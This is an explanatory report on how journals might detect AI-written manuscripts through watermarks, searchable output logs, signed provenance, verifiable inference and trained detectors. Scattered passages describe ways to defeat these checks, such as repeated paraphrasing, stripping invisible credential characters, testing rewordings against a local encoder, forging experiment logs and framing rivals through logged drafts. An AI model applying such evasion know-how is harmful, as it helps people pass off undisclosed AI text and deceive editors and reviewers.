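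Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has opened its text detector to everyone. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations includes regulators, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Scientific publishers and preprint servers aren't on the list, but it only gives examples, so a journal might get access as part of the media or through a university. It would have to apply. OpenAI has a public checking tool, but describes it as handling images and audio.

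This restricted access fits poorly with the Code's promise of detection for users and other interested parties. It is also a more immediate obstacle for editors than any weakness in the watermarks, because a journal that can't query the detector can't use even a watermark that survives well.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta has signed the Code, and its researchers built TextSeal. But Hamamoto cautions that signing the Code doesn't mean a company has shipped a mark. OpenAI, for example, signed months before it announced a text watermark.

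xAI was not on the Commission's list of signatories as of the 24 September update. Hamamoto found no help page saying that Grok, xAI's chatbot, watermarks its text. Editors therefore have no known test for Grok's writing, although xAI may still be complying with the law, because it could mark its output in some other way.

Hamamoto's examples of signatories include European, American and Canadian developers but no Chinese ones. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot in the EU has the same duty under Article 50 as an American one. In China, developers follow separate rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025. These require a service that generates text to add a visible notice to it and put a hidden label in the metadata of files. They encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

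These rules may help readers of social media, but they do little to help journal editors, because a researcher who copies paragraphs into a manuscript leaves behind both the notice and the file's metadata. The rules also let a user ask for text without the visible notice if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it.

The United States has no federal watermarking requirement, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, though several states have passed their own laws. California's AI Transparency Act, enacted in 2024, requires large providers to disclose AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it doesn't cover text. OpenAI therefore has no legal reason in its home state to extend textGrain to American users.

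### Gaps in coverage

Among the commercial services, the largest source of unmarked text is probably ChatGPT use outside the EU. Suppose half of the AI text that reaches a journal comes from ChatGPT, and a tenth of that half comes from authors in the EU. OpenAI's mark would then be in at most 5% of the journal's AI text, and even a perfect detector of the mark would miss the other 45% that came from ChatGPT. The journal's location makes no difference, so a paper written with ChatGPT in Ohio and submitted to a publisher in Amsterdam has no mark.

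API use matters more for slop than its share of ordinary users would suggest. Someone who wants to mass-produce papers will probably write a script that calls a model hundreds of times rather than paste prompts into a chat window one at a time. That script gets marked text from Claude but unmarked text from OpenAI's models, unless its author turns the watermark on.

The law closes part of this gap. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not the models inside them, so a company that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's API and sells it in the EU must itself mark the output. The company would probably do this by turning on OpenAI's watermark, since Wilson Sonsini expects many such companies to need their suppliers' help. The requirement doesn't cover products sold only outside the EU, and in practice it is unlikely to affect private scripts.

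Older, unmarked text will be a problem for a while, but a shrinking one. The law doesn't require anyone to go back and mark text from before August 2026, and providers of existing systems had four more months to start marking. Papers often take many months to get from first draft to submission, so during 2027 editors will still receive manuscripts drafted with Claude or ChatGPT before either company marked anything. A negative test on those manuscripts won't show that they were written without AI.

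Open-weight models are the hardest gap to close. Their parameters are public, so anyone can download one and run it on a private computer. Whoever runs the model controls the software that picks each token, and so can leave the watermark out. Hamamoto notes that the SynthID-Text researchers acknowledge this limit.

Article 50 covers open-source systems, although the AI Act exempts them from many of its other rules. A company that hosts an open-weight model as a chatbot for EU users must therefore mark the text the model generates. When a researcher runs the same model on a university server, there is no provider in between to mark the text, and a regulator would have no obvious way to find out about it.

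## The case for output logs that journals could search

A provider could keep a copy of the text its model generates and let journals check whether passages in a submission match, without changing how the model picks words. Because the search compares the text itself, it would work for models that have no watermark. It would also work for passages such as routine methods paragraphs, where the wording is so predictable that a watermark leaves almost no signal. A search for similar content as well as identical wording might find passages that the author has reworded.

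The idea of searchable logs comes from Krishna, Song and colleagues, who proposed and tested it as a remedy for paraphrasing in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They had built DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs, and found that it defeated the detectors of the time.

### How the search works

The provider passes each output through an encoder, a program that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It stores these vectors. When a journal submits a passage, the encoder turns that into a vector $y'$ too, and the software compares it with every stored vector $y_i$ and keeps the highest score:

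$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{y' \cdot y_i}{|y'|\,|y_i|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose these had two: (3, 4) for the passage and (4, 3) for a stored output. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 24. Each vector has length 5, so the score is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If the provider has set the threshold at 0.9, the search flags the passage. An exact copy of a stored output scores 1, and rewording lowers the score.

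Krishna and colleagues also tried BM25, an older method that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the passage, giving rare words more weight. It outperformed the vector search throughout, which somewhat undercuts the claim that the search works by matching meaning. Scientific prose uses many terms, such as "serum ferritin", that have no good synonym. That should make a reworded paper easier to find, but legitimate papers on the same subject use the same terms.

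The computing looks manageable. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's output in 2023 would fill about 5 terabytes a month. Even a hundred times that is small next to the 100,000 terabytes they cite for Google's search index. Searching for exact copies is already fast at this scale. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's answer against 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds, on one machine. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable with an index less than half that size. Neither system would find a reworded passage.

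### Results on reworded text

In their first comparison, Krishna and colleagues had language models write answers of about 300 tokens and reworded them with DIPPER at its heaviest setting. They set every detector to flag 1% of human answers. For GPT2-XL, rewording cut the green-list watermark's detection rate from 100% to 55.8%. Searching 3,000 stored answers still detected 97.8% of the reworded answers with BM25 and 87.7% with vectors.

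They then built two much larger databases of 15 million outputs each, one from a model trained to write like Project Gutenberg's books and the other from a model trained to write like Wikipedia. They reworded 2,000 of the outputs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the search found 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones. It caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token passages, but performance levelled off at around 50 tokens, well below the 200 at which the EU's code starts to require a watermark.

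*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) later confirmed that searching a log does at least as well as a watermark on machine-reworded text. But it found that searching does worse when AI passages make up only a quarter or a tenth of a human document, because the surrounding human text dilutes the match. A journal could avoid much of this dilution by searching paragraph by paragraph, if the provider had divided its outputs in a similar way.

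The search's other weakness is repeated rewording. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), five rounds of rewording reduced its accuracy to nearly 50%. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that the search may have failed because the text's meaning had changed. Such a change would deter an author who cares what the paper says, but many people who produce slop presumably don't care.

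### False matches in a growing log

The more outputs a log stores, the more likely a human-written passage is to resemble one by chance. Suppose searching a log of 15 million outputs wrongly flags 1% of human passages. If matches were independent and the similarity threshold stayed the same, searching a log 100 times as large would wrongly flag 63% of them, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The provider would have to raise the threshold, and would then miss more reworded outputs.

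Krishna and colleagues found that detection fell as their database of outputs grew. With false positives held at 1%, going from 1 million outputs to 15 million lowered detection from 98.3% to 97.3% for book passages and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month at the time, so one month's log would have been over 130 times as large as their biggest database. If detection kept falling by the same number of points with each fifteenfold increase, at that size it would be about 95% for books and 63% for Wikipedia, which scientific papers probably resemble more.

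This is a crude extrapolation, and actual results could be better or worse. Krishna and colleagues used basic search methods, and they suggest training an encoder for the task. They also suggest searching only outputs from the period when the author probably wrote the text. That would work well for a college essay set two weeks ago, but less well for a paper that someone may have drafted at any time in the past two years.

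On the other side, *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how close each of 192 million web documents was to its nearest neighbour. Near-matches increased at a predictable rate in collections of up to about a million documents, and much faster in those with more than 10 million. In a collection written entirely by AI, this faster growth began at about a tenth of the size. The paper studied training data, and a human paper may be further from its nearest AI text than AI texts are from each other. But a log would consist almost entirely of AI text and be far larger than either collection.

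*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists searching stored outputs as an effective defence against rewording, though most of the published evidence for it dates from 2023. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that testing it on billions of outputs probably requires a provider's own database.

Journals would also check whole papers, not single passages. A paper of 7,500 tokens contains 25 passages of 300 tokens, and if each has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 22%. Requiring three matches would reduce that to about 0.2% if the errors were independent, but in formulaic research they wouldn't be. Thousands of papers describe the NHANES survey in nearly the same words, so an honest paper that uses the dataset could match the log in several places.

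### Human writing in the log

Models sometimes output text that a person wrote. If a researcher pastes in her own manuscript and asks for grammar corrections, the model returns the whole manuscript with a few changes, and the provider logs it. When she submits the paper, the journal's search of the logs finds an almost perfect match. A watermark test would probably not flag the paper.

The same mechanism would let someone frame a rival by pasting the rival's draft into a chatbot and asking it to fix the commas. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports that spoofing a log search is easy.

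Krishna and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which a model recites a human text it memorised in training, such as the Gettysburg Address. They suggest also searching the training data and discounting any match that appears there. But an unpublished manuscript isn't in the training data, so this wouldn't help the researcher.

A more promising fix is to compare each output with the user's prompt and log only the passages that the model substantially changed. This would lose little when the pasted text came from the same provider's model, because the log would already contain the original. But it would miss text from an open-weight model that an author pasted in for polishing.

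### Retention, privacy law and the EU Code

A log is useful only if it still contains the text when a journal receives the paper. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days, even for users who had opted out of saving their history. A log that went back 30 days would not include text generated in January for a paper submitted in June. Many business customers also have contracts under which the provider stores none of their text, and a university or drug company with unpublished results has good reason to want such a contract.

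The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a strong enough reason to override such requests temporarily, and point to the law's exceptions for free expression, legal claims and legal obligations. The exception for legal claims might well cover a dispute over a particular text, but it is a poor fit for routine screening of manuscripts. The exception for legal obligations would help only if a law required logging.

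The EU has so far decided against requiring output logs. According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft of the EU's code called for fingerprinting and logging "where necessary". The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), makes both optional. The Code accepts that direct logging may suit text, but says that neither method is enough alone, so a provider can't keep a log instead of adding a watermark. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Code gives little detail on how either method should work in practice.

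A provider that keeps a log must limit it to outputs. This rules out one of Krishna and colleagues' ideas, storing prompts along with outputs to catch people who generate a paper in small pieces. The provider must also delete the log once it has served its purpose and give users control over what it logs and for how long.

Logging probably won't work as a way to catch slop if users control it. Someone who mass-produces papers could turn it off, and the log would mostly contain the work of people who had nothing to hide or never looked at the settings. A compulsory log would solve this, but it would record nearly everything anyone wrote with AI, including journalists' work with confidential sources and patients' questions about a diagnosis.

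A different kind of law would let developers choose the method. A group that included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio proposed one in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*. Each developer would have to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its model's output before releasing the model publicly. A developer could then rely on a log alone if the log worked well enough, but would still have to comply with privacy law.

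### Fingerprints and private search

Searching a log exposes unpublished research in two ways. The journal has to show the provider a confidential manuscript, and anyone allowed to search can learn something about what other users have written. A scientist who suspected that a competitor had linked a certain drug to liver damage could write a plausible abstract about it and search the log for a match. Krishna and colleagues suggest allowing only trusted users, limiting how often they can search, and answering only yes or no. These measures would slow the scientist down, but a yes would still be evidence that another user had written about the link.

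Storing fingerprints instead of text would reduce the damage if someone stole the log. An ordinary cryptographic hash can't match reworded text, because changing one comma produces a completely different hash. SimHash, which *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, gives similar vectors similar codes. In effect, it draws random planes through the space of vectors and records a 0 or a 1 for the side of each plane a vector falls on. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so their codes differ in about 10% of the digits, while the codes of vectors at right angles differ in about half. A 256-digit code takes up 32 bytes, so two billion outputs would need only 64 gigabytes, although storing a separate code for each paragraph would multiply that.

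Short codes are less precise than the vectors they come from, so they would add to the errors. A match would also be hard to contest if the provider had deleted the text, because neither the editor nor the accused author could compare the two passages to see whether the match was a coincidence. The scientist with the plausible abstract could still test her guess, because the search works the same way.

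Private search would let journals check a manuscript without showing it to the provider. The European Commission's Code encourages providers to ask only for a derivative of a text that doesn't reveal its meaning. Hashes of short runs of words would hide the meaning reasonably well, but would find only exact copies. A vector that can match reworded text has to carry some of the meaning, so the provider would learn roughly what the paper was about. Encrypting the vector could prevent this, but would take much more computing. The provider would also have trouble spotting an author who submitted draft after draft until one passed, and spotting such authors is one of the safeguards that Krishna and colleagues propose.

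If journals compute the vectors themselves, they need a copy of the encoder, and slop authors would probably get one too. An author could then score each rewording against the model's original text on his own computer, and stop when the score was comfortably low. Krishna and colleagues argue that attackers can't reproduce the detector because they don't have the log, but the only entry this author needs is the text the model gave him, which he already has.

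Publishers could also keep their own pool of suspected AI-written texts, without the provider's help. *SEFD* (2024) describes a method in which the checker adds a text to the pool if a detector judges it to be AI-written and nothing similar is already there, then compares later texts with the pool. This could catch a paper that an author rewords and sends to one journal after another. But the method relies on the original arriving before the reworded version, and an author who rewords a paper before submitting it anywhere never sends the original.

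## The case for signed outputs and records of how the work was done

Watermarks and output logs help find AI use that an author may be hiding. Another approach is to let authors prove how they worked, and to look harder at papers that come without proof. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue for doing this with experiments. They have a stake in the idea because they built K-Veritas, a recording tool. Under their plan, a signed record would at first be optional and would earn a paper a badge. Eventually, conferences would reject papers without one or give them extra scrutiny. Keita and Homan say this would protect honest researchers, whose results currently look no more trustworthy than invented ones.

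An editor can infer something from a missing record of how the work was done only if most honest authors attach one and most slop authors don't. Suppose 20% of honest authors and 5% of slop authors attach a record. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a paper is slop by only 1.2 (95% divided by 80%). If 90% of honest authors and 30% of slop authors attach one, the multiplier is 7. But if records become so easy to produce that 85% of slop authors attach one, it falls to 1.5.

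### How a digital signature works

With the watermarks that providers use today, anyone who has the key that tests for a mark can also create the mark, so providers can't safely publish it. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a text, its software:

1. computes a hash of the text, a short code that any edit would change;
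2. uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature;
3. sends the text and the signature together.

An editor hashes the text she received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the hash. If anyone has altered the text, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes, even after studying many genuine ones.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. It doesn't prove that the text is true, or even that the signer wrote it, since a model may return text that a user pasted in.

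### Content credentials

A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata about where the file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body, sets the standard for these notes. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes three parts of a credential. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which program created it and when. The claim ties the assertions to the file's contents with a hash. The signature covers the claim, so any change to the file or the assertions can be detected.

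Claude attaches credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. Anthropic's free tool, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, looks for these credentials in the browser, so an editor can check a figure without uploading it. The tool doesn't check text, and a positive result means only that Claude may have made or processed the file.

The standard allows much more detail. In a tagged PDF, writing software could record that AI wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section. Another field can name the model, indicate how closely a person supervised it, and give the subject using arXiv's categories. A credential can also include the prompts, although C2PA warns that these may contain personal information. An editor could learn far more from a complete credential than from a watermark about how much of the wording came from a model. But most of these fields are optional, and software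 can record only the information available to it. If an author retypes a chatbot's paragraph from another window, the program detects only a person typing.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises readers to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. Applying that advice to manuscripts today would cast suspicion on almost every author, because only 54 products had passed C2PA's conformance programme by mid-May 2026. Credentials, like other metadata, also do not carry over when an author copies text out of a file, and OpenAI notes that uploading the file can remove them.

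C2PA has a method for embedding a credential in plain text so that it survives copying. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally select a particular form of the character before them. A byte has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the credential as one invisible character. Constable and Hadley (2026), who work on Unicode, object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that this breaks the standard's rules for those characters. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for a program that implements the method, C2PA reserves it for cases where nothing else is feasible.

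A simple script can delete the invisible characters. The signature also stops matching as soon as the author edits a word, because the hash covers the exact text. Honest authors edit their drafts too, so few of these credentials would reach a journal intact.

### Signatures hidden in the wording

In *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) put the signature into the choice of words instead. The model first writes a short opening passage. The software hashes and signs it, which in their later tests gave a string of 328 bits, then embeds the bits one at a time in the text that follows. In one setting, the model writes the next 16 characters and the software hashes them to get a 0 or a 1. If the bit is wrong, the software discards those characters and the model tries again, so each bit takes two attempts on average.

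Anyone can recover the bits by hashing the same pieces of text, then check the signature with the provider's public key. A journal could therefore test a confidential manuscript on its own computer. Text written by a person would practically never pass, because its wording would have to encode a valid signature by chance.

The method's weakness is that it needs long stretches of unedited text. In the published version, Fairoze and colleagues report that one signature took up about 1,000 tokens in the more compact settings and 2,000 in the least compact. Only a passage about twice that long is certain to contain a whole signature, so the guarantee requires at least 2,000 unedited tokens, or about 1,500 words. Each hash also depends on the text before it, so changing one word can garble every bit that follows.

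Low-entropy wording makes a signature hard to embed, even before the author edits anything. If only one continuation fits and it gives the wrong bit, trying again won't help. An error-correcting code lets the software embed a few wrong bits and continue, but the tests allowed at most two per signature. The stock phrases of a methods section could reach that limit quickly.

The scheme's proof against forgery is also limited. It shows that any text that passes the test shares a passage with the model's genuine output, but in the basic version that passage need only be as long as the short opening. Someone could copy a genuine opening and plant its signature in new text, although Fairoze and colleagues say they can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap.

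*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A text should pass if it is close to something the model wrote, and nobody should be able to make a text that passes but isn't close. An ordinary signature can't do this, because changing one letter breaks it. Lin and colleagues instead build signatures from a hash that still allows similar texts to be compared. The signature should still verify if an author replaces five words in a long passage, but not if she replaces most of the words.

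Lin and colleagues' detector can also return the passage the model originally wrote, without searching a stored log. An editor could then compare the two versions to see how much the author changed. Lin and colleagues suggest teachers could use this to decide whether a student's use of AI was permissible.

The guarantees assume that the model's wording is unpredictable enough and that forgers have limited computing power. They also cover only substitutions. The method compares texts position by position, so inserting or deleting one word, as authors often do, shifts everything after it. Lin and colleagues offer definitions and proofs rather than tested software, so it is unclear how long a passage the method would need in practice.

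### Private tests that a provider can't falsify

With an ordinary watermark, a journal has to show the provider a confidential manuscript and then trust the answer. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, keep a green-list watermark but change how the test works. The provider first publishes a signed record that commits it to one secret key, $k$, and to an exact statistical test. Then:

1. For each token and the few tokens before it, the journal computes a number, $h$. It hides $h$ by raising it to a random power, $r$.
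2. The provider raises the result to the power $k$ and returns it, with a proof that it used the key it committed to.
3. The journal checks the proof and undoes its own random power:

$$\left((h^r)^k\right)^{1/r} = h^k$$

4. The journal uses $h^k$ to work out whether the token is green, then counts the green tokens itself.

The calculation uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work out $r$ or $k$ from the results. The provider learns nothing about the text except its rough length. It can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a wrong answer as right. The journal keeps a transcript, so an appeals panel with the manuscript could confirm a result that an author disputed without the provider's help.

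VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged 6 of a million unmarked ones. Paraphrasing greatly weakened it and every other scheme Luan and colleagues tested. A positive result is good evidence only if nobody uses the key outside the models the provider declared and the author didn't assemble the text by trial and error against the detector. Luan and colleagues had in mind organisations checking their own documents, but a journal has less reason to assume that nobody is trying to fool the test.

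### Proof that a named model produced an output

A signature shows who issued a text, but the reader still has to trust the provider about which model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as answering with a smaller model or cutting its reasoning short. This matters for honest research too, because many papers report how well a named model performs. *Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that could help: trusted hardware, reruns by other parties, statistical fingerprints and cryptographic proofs.

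In hardware attestation, a chip holds a private key and uses it to sign a hash of the software the chip is running. The reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

With a cryptographic proof, the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters $W$ without revealing them. It then proves that the output $y$ satisfies

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

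where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a random seed that the provider didn't choose, and $F$ is the procedure for running the model. Anyone can check the proof later without having the model or trusting a chip maker.

Proofs like this have been slow. *Sable* cites an earlier system that needed up to 15 minutes per inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a random sample of the model's calculations, so its guarantee is partly statistical. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method adds less than 1% to the running time of LLaMA2, an older open-weight model.

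A proof may also cover a different model from the one customers use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that a copy of the model with simplified arithmetic produced the output, but acknowledges that this can't show that the copy behaves like the original. In early experiments, one such copy produced nonsense. *FlashProve-Next* aims to cover the model customers use while keeping that model's design secret.

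Even perfect proof that a model generated a piece of text would do little to expose slop, because an author could show that Claude wrote one paragraph but not that she wrote the next one without it.

### Writing histories and agents' logs

An author who wants to show that she wrote a paper herself needs a record of the writing. Google Docs and Overleaf already keep earlier versions of a document. If those versions show a discussion section growing over three weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, they are reasonable evidence that a person worked on it. If 3,000 words were pasted in at once, a journal editor might ask where they came from, although many people draft in another program. C2PA's standard could make these histories harder to alter, because it has a label for human edits and lets each program add a signed entry.

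This evidence is weak against anyone who expects the check. An author can retype a chatbot's text, and a script could type it with pauses and corrections. A detailed history is also intrusive, since it would show an editor when the author works and what remarks she deleted. Like a watermark, the history covers only the wording, not the research behind it.

When an AI agent does the research, software can record its work directly. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that saves its plans before the experiments that use them, logs every human input and model call, and lists each claim with its evidence. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that linking claims to evidence is essential, because a list of prompts and commands doesn't show which result supports which claim. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*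 (2026) proposes certificates for agents' findings, each tied to a registered model, a budget and a record that reviewers can replay offline.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a hash chain to detect tampering with an agent's log. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. Someone could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, so the system regularly posts a summary hash to a public blockchain, where nobody can change it. In tests, the full system caught every edited, deleted or reordered entry, with no false alarms. Posting the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

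However, Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that every event reaches the log, and their guarantees protect only entries made before an attacker takes over the machine. A dishonest author controls the machine from the start, and could write a fictional log and post its hashes on schedule. K-Veritas, which can record agents as well as experiments, partly addresses this by logging each action of a chosen kind before it takes effect. This prevents an agent from skipping the log only while the agent works through the recorder.

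### A paper with a signed log of its experiments

Keita and Homan illustrate the need for a log by showing two tables of results and asking the reader which one came from a real experiment, when neither did.

Suppose a researcher submits a paper on a new method for classifying X-rays and reports 91% accuracy. She trained the model under K-Veritas, which only required adding a short prefix to her usual command. The tool hashed her code before and after each run, captured everything the program printed, and measured processor and memory use every second. At the end, it reduced the session to a 64-character hash and sent the hash to a separate service, which signed it with a key she doesn't have. The service didn't receive her data or results. The journal gets a signed report and a copy of the code.

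The report lists five runs on 3 March. One crashed, and the others gave accuracies of 84%, 86%, 85% and 91%. Unless the researcher tampered with her computer's operating system, the editor can be confident that this code ran five times, in this order, and printed these numbers. If the paper had reported 93%, the mismatch would be obvious. The tool registers each run with the service as it ends, even if it crashes, so the editor can also ask why the paper mentions only the last run.

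A program could just print "91%". Someone who read the code would see this, and the measurements would expose it if the paper claimed hours of training on a graphics processor. They would be less useful for a typical NHANES paper, because a regression on a few thousand people takes seconds and barely shows up in the measurements. The tool also can't record what happens away from the computer, so it can hash a file of laboratory readings but can't check that anyone took them.

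The log also can't show whether the researcher left out failed runs. She might have tried 40 versions on another computer, then repeated the best one under K-Veritas with the same random seed. Suppose none was really better than existing methods, but each had an independent 5% chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looked better would be $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$. A paper that reported only that version would be misleading even though every entry in the log was accurate.

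A plan agreed in advance makes omissions easier to spot. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes study contracts, in which a person approves a list of expected runs before the work starts. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record has to account for the other four. Waks and Glocker tested the idea on eight pairs of study packages, each with one sound version and one with a planted fault. At least 16 of 18 AI reviewers caught contradictions such as unequal budgets, but only one noticed that a required results file was missing. A simple program that had the contract caught all eight faults. Waks and Glocker had given it a specific rule for each fault, which favored the program, but it makes sense that reviewers would miss a file they had no reason to expect.

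Someone has to approve each contract, and arXiv receives far too many papers for that. If authors registered plans without approval, one person could register a hundred and submit only those that worked, so journals would need to see the whole list. The researcher could still do her 40 trial runs before registering anything.

None of these records shows that the research question was worth asking. Keita and Homan accept that a badly designed experiment with verified numbers is still a bad experiment. An AI agent could register a plan for a formulaic NHANES paper, run the regression once under K-Veritas, and submit the paper with a flawless log. The log would add almost nothing to the cost of producing the paper, so someone who mass-produces such papers could attach one to each.

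## The case for detectors that need no help from the model's maker

A post-hoc detector needs only the text, whereas watermarks and output logs need the provider's cooperation and signed records need the author's. A journal can therefore run a detector on a paper written with an open-weight model, with ChatGPT outside the EU, or in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI marked anything. If such detectors are accurate enough, journals have little need for new duties on providers.

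The case for detectors that work without the model maker's help has become much stronger. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including academic writing, peer reviews and student essays. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a written prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs, though the finding that general models do just as well is unlikely to help the company's sales.

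These detectors are also affordable. At list prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If papers average 5,000 words, screening all arXiv submissions for September 2026 would cost about $100,000 with Pangram and probably less than a tenth of that with Sol.

General models also give reasons and quote the passages they rely on, so an editor can check their reasoning, but some of the reasons are bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used that argument on human work that a model had reworded, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. Using these models in peer review also risks exposing anonymous reviewers. With a similar prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a machine-learning conference.

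### How a trained classifier works

A trained classifier learns from examples of human and AI writing. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, built one for mathematical papers:

1. They took passages from arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT.
2. They gave a language model the rest of each paper and had it write the missing passage in the same style. They used 15 models in all.
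3. They trained an open-weight model to tell the two versions apart and to output the probability that a passage is AI-written.
4. They ran the result on about 350,000 other human passages and set the threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of them.

Because both versions of a passage cover the same material, the classifier has to learn differences in style. It flagged correct AI proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, and none of the human proofs that contained errors.

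SnapJudge reads an image of the page because extracting text from a PDF scrambles the formulas. It caught 92% of proofs and 93% of prose from leading commercial models, and 93% of each from ten open-weight models. Huang and colleagues released the detector, so a journal could run it on its own computers without sharing confidential manuscripts.

### How a probability-based test works

The other main kind of detector doesn't learn from labelled examples. It runs the text through a language model and records the probability, $p_t$, that the model gave to each token that actually appears. From these it computes the text's perplexity:

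$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

The perplexity is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 20 if it gave every token 0.05. Chatbots mostly produce likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity.

A sentence such as "All participants gave written informed consent" is predictable whoever wrote it. Binoculars, the detector that caught 24% of AI papers in the test by Oh and colleagues, tries to allow for this by using a second model and comparing how surprising the text is with how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. Text that is still unusually predictable after that adjustment is more likely to come from a chatbot.

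This approach doesn't need retraining for each new model, but it now does badly on scientific text. When Huang and colleagues set Binoculars to flag 0.1% of human passages, it caught only 0.1% of the passages from leading commercial models, no better than guessing.

### Tests on recent models

Trained classifiers do much better, but their results depend on the material. In a small check for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged all 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of 200 human texts.

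Huang and colleagues gave Pangram 4 a harder test, using text extracted from PDFs of mathematical papers. On its standard settings, Pangram caught 69% of the prose and 32% of the proofs written by leading models. With the threshold reset to flag 0.1% of human passages, it caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out while the team was finishing the paper, and Pangram caught at most a quarter of their passages. Pangram had supplied $5,000 in credits for the experiments, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

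Part of the gap between this result and the 97% comes from the test's design. Each passage was short, and the model had a whole human paper to imitate. A slop paper that a model writes from start to finish gives a detector far more evidence. Pangram's technical report also excludes mathematical prompts from its evaluation.

But the design doesn't explain the drop from older models to newer ones, which SnapJudge also showed. At a stricter threshold, it caught between 20% and 43% of passages from the two new models, depending on the model and the type of passage. Huang and colleagues then added 1,150 passages from those models to its training data, and the range rose to between 59% and 75%. Anyone with a paid account can generate that many passages, so keeping a detector current doesn't require the provider's cooperation. But authors who use the newest model have an advantage until detectors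 are updated.

### Text that authors polished with AI

Detectors are less accurate on human writing that a model has edited. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish peer reviews from 2017 or earlier and write new reviews of the same papers. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%. But Pangram and GPTZero labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews, respectively, as AI-written, even though both have a "mixed" category.

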